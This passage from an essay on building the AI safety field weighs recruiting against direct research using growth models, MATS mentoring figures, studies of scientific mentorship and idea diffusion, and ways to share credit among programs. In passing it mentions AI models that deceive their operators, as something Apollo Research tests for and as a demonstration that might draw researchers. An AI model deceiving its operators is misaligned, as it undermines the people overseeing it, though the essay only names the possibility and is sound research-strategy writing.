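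Putting half the members into research for those three years changes the two outcomes to 45 and 1.8. The expected total falls by about a quarter, but the group no longer risks having done no research if the deadline comes early. Anyone who thinks the first few years of research matter much more than the sixtieth should accept the smaller total, and most people who worry about advanced AI presumably do.

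A person choosing a job can use the multiplier as before, without a plan for the whole field. The time to the deadline limits the length of each recruit's career, and compounding adds a further factor for the people those recruits bring in.

### How large is the compounding factor?

Suppose a field grows steadily at a rate g, where g now stands for the growth of the whole field and not for one recruiter's results. Suppose too that every member causes an equal share of the growth. One extra member today then becomes e^(gt) members after t years. Adding up their working years until the deadline and dividing by the T years that the first member would have worked alone gives

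compounding factor = (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ (gT)

For a field that grows by 25% a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.25, or about 0.223. The factor is then about 1.4 over three years, 1.8 over five and 3.7 over ten.

Over five years, counting everyone the recruit brings in, and everyone those people bring in, nearly doubles the recruit's value. That is much less dramatic than the phrase "exponential growth" suggests. Guesses about how able recruits are, or about who would have come anyway, change the answer far more.

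It is also a very strong assumption that each member causes a proportional share of growth. A field may grow because AI is in the news, because companies pay well for safety work, or because a few organisers are unusually good. An extra researcher who never teaches or mentors anyone adds nothing to growth of that kind, so their factor should be 1. If existing members cause half of the field's growth and outside events cause the other half, the ten-year factor falls from 3.7 to 1.8. A recruit who is likely to become an organiser could have a much higher factor than the average member, which is one reason for student groups to care about who will run them next year.

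The factor also applies to people who enter the field without being recruited. A scientist who takes up alignment on their own after reading a paper may recruit as many others as someone a recruiter brought in.

### Could a movement recruit forever?

Economists have long studied when a country should invest and when it should consume. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Nuño Sempere, 2020), a draft written with effective altruism in mind, adapts their methods to a movement that has both money and members. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money for the movement. The money can be spent on direct work or recruiting, or stay invested.

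With the letters changed to match those above, the equation for the movement's size is

dN/dt = −a × N + b × e^(ct) × [m^λ × (s × N)^(1−λ)]^δ

The first term is the members who leave, and the second is those who join. The number who join depends on the money spent on recruiting (m) and the number of recruiters (s × N), and λ sets the balance between the two. b is how easy recruiting is at the start, and c is how fast it gets easier. The exponent δ determines returns to scale. Sempere sets it at 0.44, so doubling both the money and the recruiters brings in only 36% more people.

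δ has to be below 1 or the model breaks down. If a new member costs much less than they will contribute, and the movement can put all of that contribution into finding more members at the same price, the best plan is a loop of recruiting that almost instantly "takes over the world". It is the ten-million-member group again. Nobody observes such movements, so returns must diminish somewhere, although that doesn't tell us that 0.44 is the right number.

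Even with diminishing returns, the best plan leads in the long run to a constant share of members who recruit, while in almost all cases the share who do direct work shrinks towards zero. Sempere calls this a quasi-Ponzi condition, after the schemes in which each round of investors depends on finding the next. The number of direct workers keeps rising, but the movement grows faster, because the most efficient way to get more direct workers later is to keep putting people into recruitment.

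How seriously this counts against field-building depends on how fast the share in direct work shrinks. In one of Sempere's two worked examples, the movement grows by about 3% a year and the share shrinks by 0.8% a year, which would halve it in 84 years. In the other, the share shrinks by 0.02% a year and would take around 3,500 years to halve. Both periods are longer than most people who worry about AI expect to have.

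The simulation starts with $10 billion and 100,000 members, of whom 5% leave each year. A team of five can recruit five people a year on a budget of $20,000. At first nearly everyone earns money, because the model assumes that investments grow faster than wages. The share in direct work then rises to a peak and declines. Only about 0.5% of members end up in movement building, or 500 people in a movement of 100,000. Sempere soon revised that long-run share to around 20%, so the figure is weak evidence of how many recruiters a real field should have.

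Recruiting may have an enormous return at the margin and still need only a small part of the workforce, because its returns diminish as more people do it and money can replace some of their labor.

### The trap of always postponing

A movement with no deadline may keep recruiting and never start direct work. Sempere borrows a puzzle from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which waiting one more year is always better than stopping now, but waiting forever is worse than stopping at any time. Recruiting for eleven years before turning to direct work might be better than recruiting for ten, and twelve might be better still. A movement that follows this reasoning every year accomplishes nothing. The philosophers advise picking a large number and sticking to it.

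The group in the small model eventually stops recruiting because its deadline is fixed, but with a vaguer deadline it may never stop. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, however many have passed, the group always expects about ten more years. That is more than the four it needs for further recruiting to be worthwhile at g = 0.25, so it always does better in expectation by recruiting for another year. Each year of waiting enlarges the group by over a quarter and reduces the chance that it will ever be of use by a tenth. After twenty years of such decisions, each of them right in expectation, there is an 88% chance that AI arrived before anyone did any research.

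Even as a simplified case, the example shows why "there is still time to recruit" is a weak argument unless it comes with a date, or some sign of progress, that would make it false. A believer in field-building can rightly answer that nobody plans like this and that the field has plenty of researchers. Diminishing returns would also stop the process long before twenty years.

### When growth levels off

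In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021), Sempere and Phil Trammell revised the model and got a different result. If the movement is patient, meaning roughly that it discounts the future by less than its investments earn, its size now approaches a constant, as do the shares of members in direct work and in recruiting. The direct-work share no longer has to shrink to zero, so the members don't end up in a Ponzi scheme. Spending on both activities keeps growing, but in the long run almost all of it goes to one of them, which could be recruiting.

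The movement levels off in size because it loses a fixed percentage of its members each year while recruiting gets steadily harder, even with unlimited money. In a simplified version that Sempere gave to a reader, a movement with N members recruits ln N people a year, even if every member recruits. With 5% attrition, it stops growing at about 90 members, when it both gains and loses 4.5 people a year.

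Under gentler assumptions, growth never stops. If recruitment depends on the square root of the number of recruiters times the money available, a movement with growing wealth can always buy more growth. Sempere agreed that the conclusion depends on this choice and edited the post to make that clear. The version with a limit fits the common-sense point in *How valuable is movement growth?* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) that movement building can't always be better than direct work, but common sense isn't enough to work out the number at which growth stops.

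One reader noted that members drift away in the model but money never does, although donors can leave a movement too. The reply was that losing donors would amount to a lower return on investment, which would make the movement less patient. The worry soon looked well founded, because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Another reader questioned whether a movement has to recruit actively to make up for attrition, since many members had found effective altruism on their own through its writing or its work. If enough people join this way, a movement can outgrow its losses without hiring more recruiters, and the members who do recruit deserve less credit for its growth.

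For AI safety, the model's most serious omissions are the ones Sempere and Trammell name. The movement in their model can't reduce the chance of a catastrophe or do research that makes later work more effective, and alignment researchers are trying to do both. Sempere wrote in the first draft that allowing for catastrophes might favor less patient plans.

### Putting the deadline back

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) builds its model around the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which earlier models left out. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, a single funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive and wants to make a good outcome as likely as possible. The funder can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return.

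They concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, should spend at least 5%, and up to 35% in some cases. In their model, funders should spend faster the sooner they expect AGI. If the median date for AGI is 2030, they should spend an average of about 25% to 35% a year for the rest of the 2020s, depending on how hard safety is. If it is 2050, the range is roughly 5% to 15%.

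That is advice about saving and spending, and it doesn't separate research from field-building, because the model's stock of "research" includes trained researchers as well as knowledge, and community building counts as a kind of influence. A second model in the appendix is much closer to the question of when to stop recruiting. In it, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can convert them into work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer call this conversion "crunching".

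They assume that capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. Doubling the amount of crunching in a year yields only 23% more useful work, and about 61% of that work is still useful a year later. When the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan is to use up to around 3% of capacity a year for crunching at first. When the median is 2030, the figure is 5% to 10%, so most of the capacity still goes toward growth.

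The heaviest crunching begins after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is still worthwhile while the movement is growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. This is a milder form of the postponement trap. Most of the movement would still be preparing in the year AGI was most likely to arrive, which would be a strange policy to explain.

The model favors patience partly because it treats people like money, as capacity that is gone once the funder spends it on immediate work. But a researcher who spends a year on an urgent problem is still available afterwards, and probably more skilled. The appendix therefore exaggerates the downside of doing research early. Cook and Corlouer also used a curve that gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, and they say that a forecast of earlier AGI would raise early spending.

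Cook estimated the inputs and said that some got no more than five minutes' thought. The main model has around 40 inputs that a user can change. Its ranges are best used to see which beliefs favour spending sooner, not to set a budget.

The switch date is of little use to a group that can't see the deadline coming. In the main model, a "fire alarm" gives the funder the exact date when AGI will arrive. With six months' warning, and the ability to spend a tenth of the remaining money in that time, the funder does 36% better than with no warning. With a full year's warning and a fifth of the money, the funder does 56% better. A field of recruiters would gain much less from the same alarm, because people can't retrain in six months.

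Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), giving a median date of 2038 for transformative AI but a range from 3 years to 100. He now recommends a mixed portfolio instead of growth first and research afterwards. Some people would prepare for AI to arrive soon, while others would build things that will be useful only if it arrives late. In August 2026, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Ord held to the same median and couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

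Compound growth is still Ord's main example of a slow project with a large payoff. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. That estimate includes any members who would have given anyway. Reaching this size also took 17 years, and persuading people to give away part of their income is easier than persuading them to change careers.

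Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years, Ord guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time. The 80% figure fits a book, which Ord had in mind, and a training program whose graduates start research every summer. A plan to recruit for six years and then do research for four loses more value, because if transformative AI arrives at any time in the first six years, the person will have done no research.

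## Mentoring, and research that draws people in

The growth models so far assign each person to either research or recruiting, but many alignment researchers do both in the same week. Trainees produce research while they train, and a good result can bring people into a field even when nobody is trying to recruit them. As a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery wrote an award-winning paper on steering a language model by altering its internal activity. According to MATS, Panickssery then became a research scientist at Anthropic and has mentored several groups of fellows. Many of the hours spent on this work could count as either research or field-building.

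### How a fellow and a mentor work together

Applicants to MATS apply first to a broad area, such as theory or experiments on models, and then to "streams", which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and a matching process turns the rankings into a single offer. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows who start in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, each on an independent project. They should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Some mentors give more time, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists a stream at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, where two or three hours a week is not uncommon.

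Research managers take over part of the supervision. They meet most fellows weekly, ask what is holding the project up, and tell the mentor about problems the fellow may be reluctant to raise with someone who will later judge their work. After the twelve weeks, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months with much less supervision. MATS (2026) estimates that extensions make up around 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

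The most detailed figures on mentors' time come from the winter of 2023–24, when MATS placed 63 fellows with about twenty mentors. The median fellow said their mentor spent 2 hours a week communicating with them, and the mean was 3. At the mean, a mentor who met three fellows separately would have spent 9 hours a week, more than a working day. Group meetings would reduce that, but the estimates leave out the time mentors spend choosing fellows and thinking alone about their problems.

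That choice can take a lot of work. MATS selects its mentors first and lets them pick their own fellows. That winter, 429 people applied, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, taught 30 people in a remote course of lectures and live research demonstrations. The participants then worked in pairs on a short project, and Nanda chose ten for the main program, mostly based on the results. A lecture takes Nanda no more time for 30 people than for ten, but weekly meetings do.

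Mentoring takes time away from research. In MATS's survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would have come at the expense of their own projects. Some mentors would otherwise have mentored in a different program, so MATS only changed where they mentored. Research managers made up for a little of the lost time. The median mentor credited them with 4 extra productive hours over what was then a ten-week program, and the median fellow credited them with 10.

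### The papers that result

Mentors thought that 77% of the fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. Of the 63 fellows, 36 went on to a four-month extension, and MATS later reported that about 75% of those had published their results as a paper, blog post, codebase or in some other form. The retrospective gives the share with a peer-reviewed paper as 57%, once of the whole group and once of those who had published, so the share of the whole group is either 57% or about 43%. The surveys behind the retrospective had only 16 and 18 respondents. In a MATS survey of its alumni, 68% had published alignment work during or since the program, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

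By 2026, 527 people had trained at MATS and had produced more than 200 papers. In the winter program, mentors gave each trainee an average of 3 hours a week for ten weeks. If that is typical, mentors gave all 527 trainees about 16,000 hours, or eight working years, not counting the extensions. That works out to about 25 papers per year of mentoring, far more than a researcher could write alone in that time.

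But the fellows put in over a hundred working years of their own, again not counting the extensions. About a quarter of the winter group said they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and presumably some would have published it. A mentor should get credit only for the improvement in the fellow's work, which a count of papers can't measure.

### Hours given up and hours gained

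Suppose a mentor takes on one fellow for twelve weeks. Three hours a week comes to 36 hours, and choosing the fellow takes another 4, so the mentor gives up 40 hours of research. The fellow works 480 hours. Without a mentor, each of those hours would produce a fifth as much research as an hour of the mentor's, and with a mentor it produces three-tenths as much. Measured in hours of the mentor's own research,

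gain = 480 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 48 hours

multiplier = 48 ÷ 40 = 1.2

The figure of a fifth has some basis. MATS asked mentors and fellows how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as their research manager's help, and how many hours that help had saved. Their answers imply that the average mentor valued an hour at $690 and the average fellow at $160, or 23% as much. The comparison is crude because a research manager does more than save time, and mentors have higher salaries. The rise from a fifth to three-tenths is an assumption.

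Each row below changes one thing about the example.

| Case | Hours gained | Hours given up | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 48 | 40 | 1.2 |
| A third of the mentoring also advances the mentor's own project | 48 | 27 | 1.8 |
| The fellow would otherwise have done no alignment research | 144 | 40 | 3.6 |
| For three more years, at 2,000 hours a year, the fellow's work is a tenth better than it would have been (0.22 instead of 0.2) | 168 | 40 | 4.2 |
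| The mentor is four times as productive, and the fellow no better than before | 48 | 160 | 0.3 |

An ordinary mentor roughly breaks even if we count only the research done during the program, so most of the value has to come later. In its review of the summer of 2023, MATS also expected fellows' later research and careers to have more impact than what they produced during the program. This makes the multiplier hard to check, because only the smaller part of the value can be measured within a few months.

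The last row shows the same pattern as the comparison between a student group and a star scientist. An exceptional researcher loses by mentoring unless the fellow's improvement lasts. If the fellow's work stays 10% better for three more years, the mentor gives up 160 hours and gains 168, barely breaking even. But an exceptional researcher may also be an exceptional teacher, in which case both the gain and the sacrifice would be larger.

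The example leaves out money. MATS will pay each fellow in the January 2027 group $19,200 for the twelve weeks and provide housing and weekday lunches and dinners. A funder could spend that money on research directly. Anyone deciding whether to fund another place therefore has to consider the cost, though a researcher deciding whether to take on a fellow can ignore it.

### Evidence from older sciences

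Nobody has measured how much having a mentor improves an alignment researcher, but older sciences have much longer records of mentorship. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) uses data from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which lists who supervised whom among 114,666 mathematicians, going back to 1637. The study followed the 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960 to test whether mathematicians who trained many students had students who also trained many.

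To find out what chance alone would produce, Malmgren and colleagues made 1,000 artificial family trees. Each kept every mathematician's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom. They then compared the real tree with the shuffled ones:

- Mathematicians who trained fewer than three students had students who went on to train 37% more than expected.
- Those who trained ten or more, and took on the student in the first third of their career, had students who trained 29% more than expected.
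- In the last third of their career, the same prolific supervisors had students who trained 31% fewer than expected.

One possible explanation is the attention each student gets. A supervisor with one or two students can look after them well, while a famous professor with many has less time for each. If that is right, giving a mentor a fifth fellow makes the other four worse off. But selection, which the study also offers as an explanation, would produce the same pattern. Students who hope to run a large group may seek out a promising supervisor early, while less ambitious students may arrive once that supervisor is established. The shuffled trees rule out chance but can't distinguish between these explanations.

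The outcome is also a count of students, which is closer to recruiting than to research. Mathematicians with more students published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had many more students than others. This is more likely because able people with secure jobs do a lot of mentoring and research than because mentoring takes little away from research.

The supervisors also fell into two groups, one that trained about ten students each and one that mostly trained none or one. The prolific group's average barely changed over sixty years that included two world wars, though the share of mathematicians in it changed a great deal. A field with this pattern depends on a minority of its members to train the next generation. The compounding factor would be close to 1 for a typical recruit and far higher for a future supervisor.

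Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used matching to try to deal with selection. From records of nearly 40,000 scientists, they compared students whose mentors had similar reputations at the time, one of whom later won a major prize. Because the prize came afterwards, students couldn't have chosen the mentor for it. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article on the legacy of the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, reports that students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy or become stars of their field, and that the study's models explained 34% to 44% of the variation in students' success.

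Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. A student who could tell which of two equally well-known chemists had the better ideas might choose that chemist, but might also have done better in any laboratory. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students for prizes. The study is good evidence that something valuable passes between particular mentors and students, or that they find each other. It is much weaker evidence that an average newcomer would double their chances by working with a future prizewinner.

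*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) came closer to an experiment. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some mathematics departments lost many of their best professors and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their doctoral students. Waldinger compared the students' later careers and estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the quality of a department's professors made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

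This study provides the strongest causal evidence of the three, because the students didn't choose the change. But it measures the quality of a whole department, so it can't separate the effect of supervision from that of lectures, contacts or a well-known professor's recommendation. A doctorate also lasts years, whereas a MATS fellow may spend a total of 24 hours with a mentor. The three studies make it plausible that an excellent mentor has a lasting effect, but none measured the research the mentors gave up, so we can't calculate a multiplier from them.

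### How ideas spread through a field

Scientists also join fields without being invited. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes an early model of this by William Goffman and Vaun Newill, in which the papers in a new specialty "infect" scientists from the wider field around it. Those scientists then write papers that infect others, so on this view every researcher who publishes also recruits people to the specialty.

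*The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) tested models of this kind on Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations about colliding particles. In 1948, physicists had a theory of light and matter, but its more precise calculations ran to hundreds of terms, many of them infinite. Freeman Dyson showed that physicists could use Richard Feynman's diagrams to keep track of the terms and cancel the infinities. The researchers searched the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union by hand and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams.

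In the simplest model, I is the number of people who use the idea, S is the number who might still take it up, and N is everyone in the community. Then

dI/dt = β × S × (I ÷ N) − γ × I

reproduction number = β ÷ γ

where β is the number of people a user would convert each year if everyone were still open to the idea, and γ is the rate at which users stop. The reproduction number is therefore how many converts one early user makes in all. Above 1, the idea spreads. The version that fitted best adds a period of apprenticeship, and a group of skeptics who turn others against the idea.

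That version put the reproduction number at about 15 in the United States, 25 in the Soviet Union and 65 in Japan. For comparison, a group whose members each bring in two more people doubles with every generation. The American figure comes from each user converting about one person every two years for some thirty years. The researchers had only six years of American data, so they couldn't have observed influence lasting thirty years, and they say they have little confidence in this part of the estimate. Simpler models fitted the Japanese data almost as well and gave values from 17 to 105.

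The yearly rate is more useful to a field with a deadline. Someone who draws one person into the field every two years will draw in two or three over five years, and those people will need some of that time to learn.

In the three countries they studied, Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in which a few physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Almost everyone else who learned them had repeated contact with people who already used them. More than 80% of early users were graduate students or recent PhDs, because older physicists didn't retrain.

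The Cold War had cut off informal contact between American and Soviet physicists just before Feynman diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists took up the diagrams at a comparable rate only after long face-to-face visits became possible in 1955. Lev Landau, who ran the most influential seminar in Moscow, had refused to let anyone discuss them there. Japan had a new national group for particle theorists, with its own newsletter, and a university system that was growing tenfold.

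Field-builders can find a lot of support in this history. Dyson's papers were available to anyone with a library, but visits, seminars and newsletters seem to have determined how fast his method spread. A researcher could answer that without Dyson's result there would have been nothing to spread, and that Dyson taught the method in person at Princeton while still working on it.

Learning a method of calculation is also a much smaller step than changing careers. Most of these people would have become physicists anyway, in a decade when the American government was spending more than ten times as much on physics as before the war.

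### Six research fields

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) applies a similar model to whole fields, using databases of authors and papers. The reproduction number is again the yearly rate multiplied by the time a researcher stays active in the field.

| Field | Converts per researcher per year | Years active | Reproduction number | Years of apprenticeship |
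|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13 | 4.8 | 64 | 5.0 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Prions | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The 64 for cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, is the least informative of the six numbers. The field's author count rose in nearly a straight line for over twenty years, and Bettencourt and colleagues explain that the fit depends mainly on how fast the pool of potential authors grows and much less on the conversion rate. The other five numbers range from 2 to 10.

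In the model, every new author joins a field through contact with an existing one. But research on H5N1 bird flu grew after the virus infected people in Hong Kong, and interest in prions rose with the panic over mad cow disease. Somebody who started working on bird flu after reading the news would still appear in the model as another researcher's convert. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a field grew because existing members converted people or because the supply of potential members increased. Alignment has the same problem, since AI is in the news every day.

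Two of the cases do suggest that results attract people to a field. Cosmic strings and inflation were rival explanations of how structure formed in the universe, and about 15% of authors in either field had published in both. When precise measurements began to favour inflation, the number of authors working on it began to rise, while fewer new authors started working on cosmic strings.

Quantum computing attracted little interest for two decades. Then, in the mid-1990s, researchers found algorithms that would let quantum computers beat ordinary ones and built the first small demonstrations. The field began to grow quickly, and output per person rose too. Before the breakthroughs, the number of papers doubled when the number of new authors in a year doubled, but afterwards it rose to about 2.6 times as many.

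Some of the growth in quantum computing research may have come before the breakthroughs and made them more likely. To fit the data, the modelers had to make the pool of potential researchers start growing in 1990, several years before the best-known algorithms appeared.

### Adding the pull of research to the growth model

Ord's exception for early research that helps a movement grow could cover a lot of research. A paper that brings two able people into the field may have been worth writing even if its findings are out of date within three years.

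The growth models leave out research's ability to draw people in. In Sempere and Trammell's model, direct work does good but attracts nobody. A reader objected that people are more likely to join a movement that is visibly achieving something, and that AI safety in particular would attract more people if it seemed to be making progress. The modelers accepted the point but doubted that it would change their conclusions, partly because they thought a large amount of good would not impress newcomers much more than a moderate amount. The reader replied that a qualitative success, such as curing a disease, would impress newcomers more than the attempt.

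The effect is easy to add to the small model of when to stop recruiting. Suppose each recruiter still adds g people a year, and each researcher now attracts h people a year simply by doing good work. With τ years left, a new member who does research, together with everyone that research attracts, produces

V = (e^(hτ) − 1) ÷ h

units of research. A year of recruiting is worth g × V. A year of research is worth 1 + h × V, because it brings in people as well. The two are equal when V = 1 ÷ (g − h), so the group should switch to research when

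τ = −ln(1 − h/g) ÷ h

If a recruiter adds one person every four years and research attracts nobody, the switch from recruiting to research comes four years before the deadline, as before. It comes 5.1 years before the deadline if each researcher attracts one person every ten years, and 8 years before if each attracts one every five years. If research attracts people as fast as recruiters do, nobody should ever recruit. The rate at which research attracts people, h, therefore has little effect when it is small and a large effect as it approaches the recruiting rate, g.

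Asya Bergal's 2023 survey provides some evidence on how large h is for AI safety. In it, 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named the four greatest influences on their careers. University groups came first with 82 mentions. Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, had 9, and 7 of those were for its training camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing had 37, and Nick Bostrom's and Ord's had 12 each. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have done original research on AI risk, but most people read the work they wrote to persuade.

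This suggests that technical papers alone attract few people. However, Bergal's team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants to groups and programs, and may have missed machine-learning researchers who took up safety after reading a paper and never attended anything. A paper can also matter without being one of somebody's four greatest influences, for example by giving a student group something to discuss.

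Bergal acknowledges that direct work can build the field by producing evidence that an area contains important problems. A clear demonstration that a model deceives its operators, or a method simple enough for a student to extend in a summer, will probably attract more people than a long proof. But if the proof would do more for safety, a researcher who justifies their work by how many people it attracts has a reason to choose the wrong project.

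### MATS and Redwood

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, described MATS and Redwood to Bergal as two philosophies of how to increase the amount of technical safety research. Redwood hires people and works on a research agenda, while MATS trains people who mostly go on to work elsewhere. Shlegeris thought it very unclear which had done better, but called MATS at least competitive and was glad of the huge amount of research it had helped produce. Shlegeris said that a rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity".

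This praise means more coming from the head of the research organisation than it would from another field-builder, but it is about one program that succeeded. People who followed the same reasoning and started programs that failed, and researchers whose projects led nowhere, don't come up in such conversations.

Redwood and MATS aren't really separate, either. One person whose story Bergal tells met Shlegeris at a retreat run by a Harvard student group, did MATS with a mentor at Redwood, and has worked at Redwood ever since. Redwood gained a researcher and MATS a success story, and neither would have benefited as much without the other.

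Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving would move "a decent number" of people out of research and policy and into field-building. Ryan Greenblatt puts more weight on researchers doing field-building alongside their research. One reader of Bergal's post suggested that researchers could do this without changing careers by writing a course on their own subject, with volunteers to lead the discussions and AI tools to do much of the preparation.

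Greenblatt's version looks strongest for mentoring. Mentors are useful largely because they do research themselves. Even though research managers only support the supervision, 40% of the mentors who had one suggested that managers have more research experience. Because the field changes so fast, someone who leaves research to mentor full-time may be out of touch within a few years. Mentoring one fellow for three hours a week takes less than a tenth of a mentor's working time.

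## How much of a career change a program can take credit for

Whether mentoring a fellow is worth the hours depends heavily on what the fellow would otherwise have done, and the same is true of every program that trains or recruits people. Suppose 100 people have completed a fellowship that costs $40,000 per person and takes ten staff a year to run, and 80 of them now work in AI safety. The number of careers the fellowship has added depends on how many of those 80 would have worked in safety without it.

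| Would have worked in safety anyway | Careers added | Cost per added career | Careers added per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | $67,000 | 6 |
| 50 | 30 | $133,000 | 3 |
| 70 | 10 | $400,000 | 1 |

Even the bottom row may be good enough for someone deciding whether to work at a program, since one added career makes up for a year of staff time if the recruit has several useful years ahead. A funder has more reason to care which row is right.

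A fellowship can also raise its placement rate while adding fewer careers to the field. If it starts choosing applicants with stronger records, 90 of the next 100 may go into safety. But if 80 of those 90 would have done so anyway, the fellowship has added 10 careers, when it might have added 30 before. MATS has become much more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025.

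### Asking people who are already in the field

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a survey in 2023 to find out what brings people into the field. Asya Bergal's team had run a similar one in 2020. Respondents included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy guessed that the median respondent spent about three hours on the 2020 survey.

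Respondents named their top four influences without a list to choose from. In 2023, 60% of the 329 named at least one program or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up in 25% of answers, 80,000 Hours in 20%, and the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx in 12%. The 60% figure is high given that people could write anything, and some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". It would be surprising if programs that so many people named unprompted had made no difference.

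The survey doesn't show how much difference they made, because everyone who answered had already entered the field or was close to it. Suppose 250 of 1,000 students who are curious about AI risk join a university group. If one in ten students enters the field whether or not they joined, 100 will enter, including 25 members. All 25 might sincerely name the group as a major influence, since they made their friends and first argued about the subject there, even though it added nobody to the field. If only one in thirty of the students outside the group had entered, the group would have added about 17 of the same 25 members. Telling these cases apart requires information about students who never entered the field, but they don't receive the survey. Neither do people who went to one meeting, disliked it and lost interest in AI safety.

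### When several programs share a career

Marius Hobbhahn's career, one of those Bergal describes, shows that several programs can claim credit for the same person. Somebody gave Hobbhahn a copy of the book *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015. Hobbhahn later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work and began safety research in 2022 on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. After taking part in MATS in early 2023, Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

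MATS's 2024 report on its alumni quotes a claim that Apollo would not exist without MATS. But in a discussion of *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, an Apollo employee credits the camp with bringing them into the field and says five of their colleagues also attended it. Whoever gave away the book could claim some credit too. All of these claims may be true, but adding them up would count Apollo more than once.

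An example with two programs shows why. The table gives a student's chance of a safety career in two different situations.

| Programs the student attends | Each program needs the other | Either program is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Student group only | 30% | 80% |
| Fellowship only | 20% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

When each program needs the other, closing the group would lower the student's chance from 90% to 20%, so the group can claim 0.7 of a career. Closing the fellowship would lower it to 30%, so the fellowship can claim 0.6. Those claims total 1.3 careers, but the two programs together added only 0.8. When either program is enough, each can claim just 0.1, and neither can claim the remaining 0.6.

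A funder considering closing one program while the others continue needs that program's own figure. A funder comparing all field-building with research needs the joint figure of 0.8. The funder can also split the joint figure by giving each program its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. In the first situation, the group gets 0.45 and the fellowship 0.35. This shares credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either program closed.

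Evaluators have mostly relied on judgement. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a nonprofit that helps people find work in animal charities, interviews people who found such work after taking its course and assigns itself part of the credit. It measures this credit in units, where one unit is the value of adding a top candidate who would not otherwise have existed and who takes an average role. It estimated the course's total at 5 units, based on the placements it knew about.

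Overlapping claims could be common in AI safety. Christopher Clay looked up the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships in technical research, policy or journalism. Of these, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, 80 of them beforehand and 72 afterwards. The nine programs' separate totals add up to 665, which overcounts people by 18. Programs outside the nine add further overlap. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

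Clay was surprised that only 12% of fellows had done an earlier fellowship, and concluded that most come from outside the usual routes into the field. But by that measure, someone who had spent three years in a university group and never done a fellowship would count as an outsider. Clay calls the share of people who would have entered the field without a fellowship "The Golden Egg" and has asked others to look for it. The profiles alone aren't enough to estimate it, because they cover only people who got in.

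### What MATS alumni report

MATS's 2024 report covers its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total. One respondent worked on making AI more capable, an outcome discussed in the next section.

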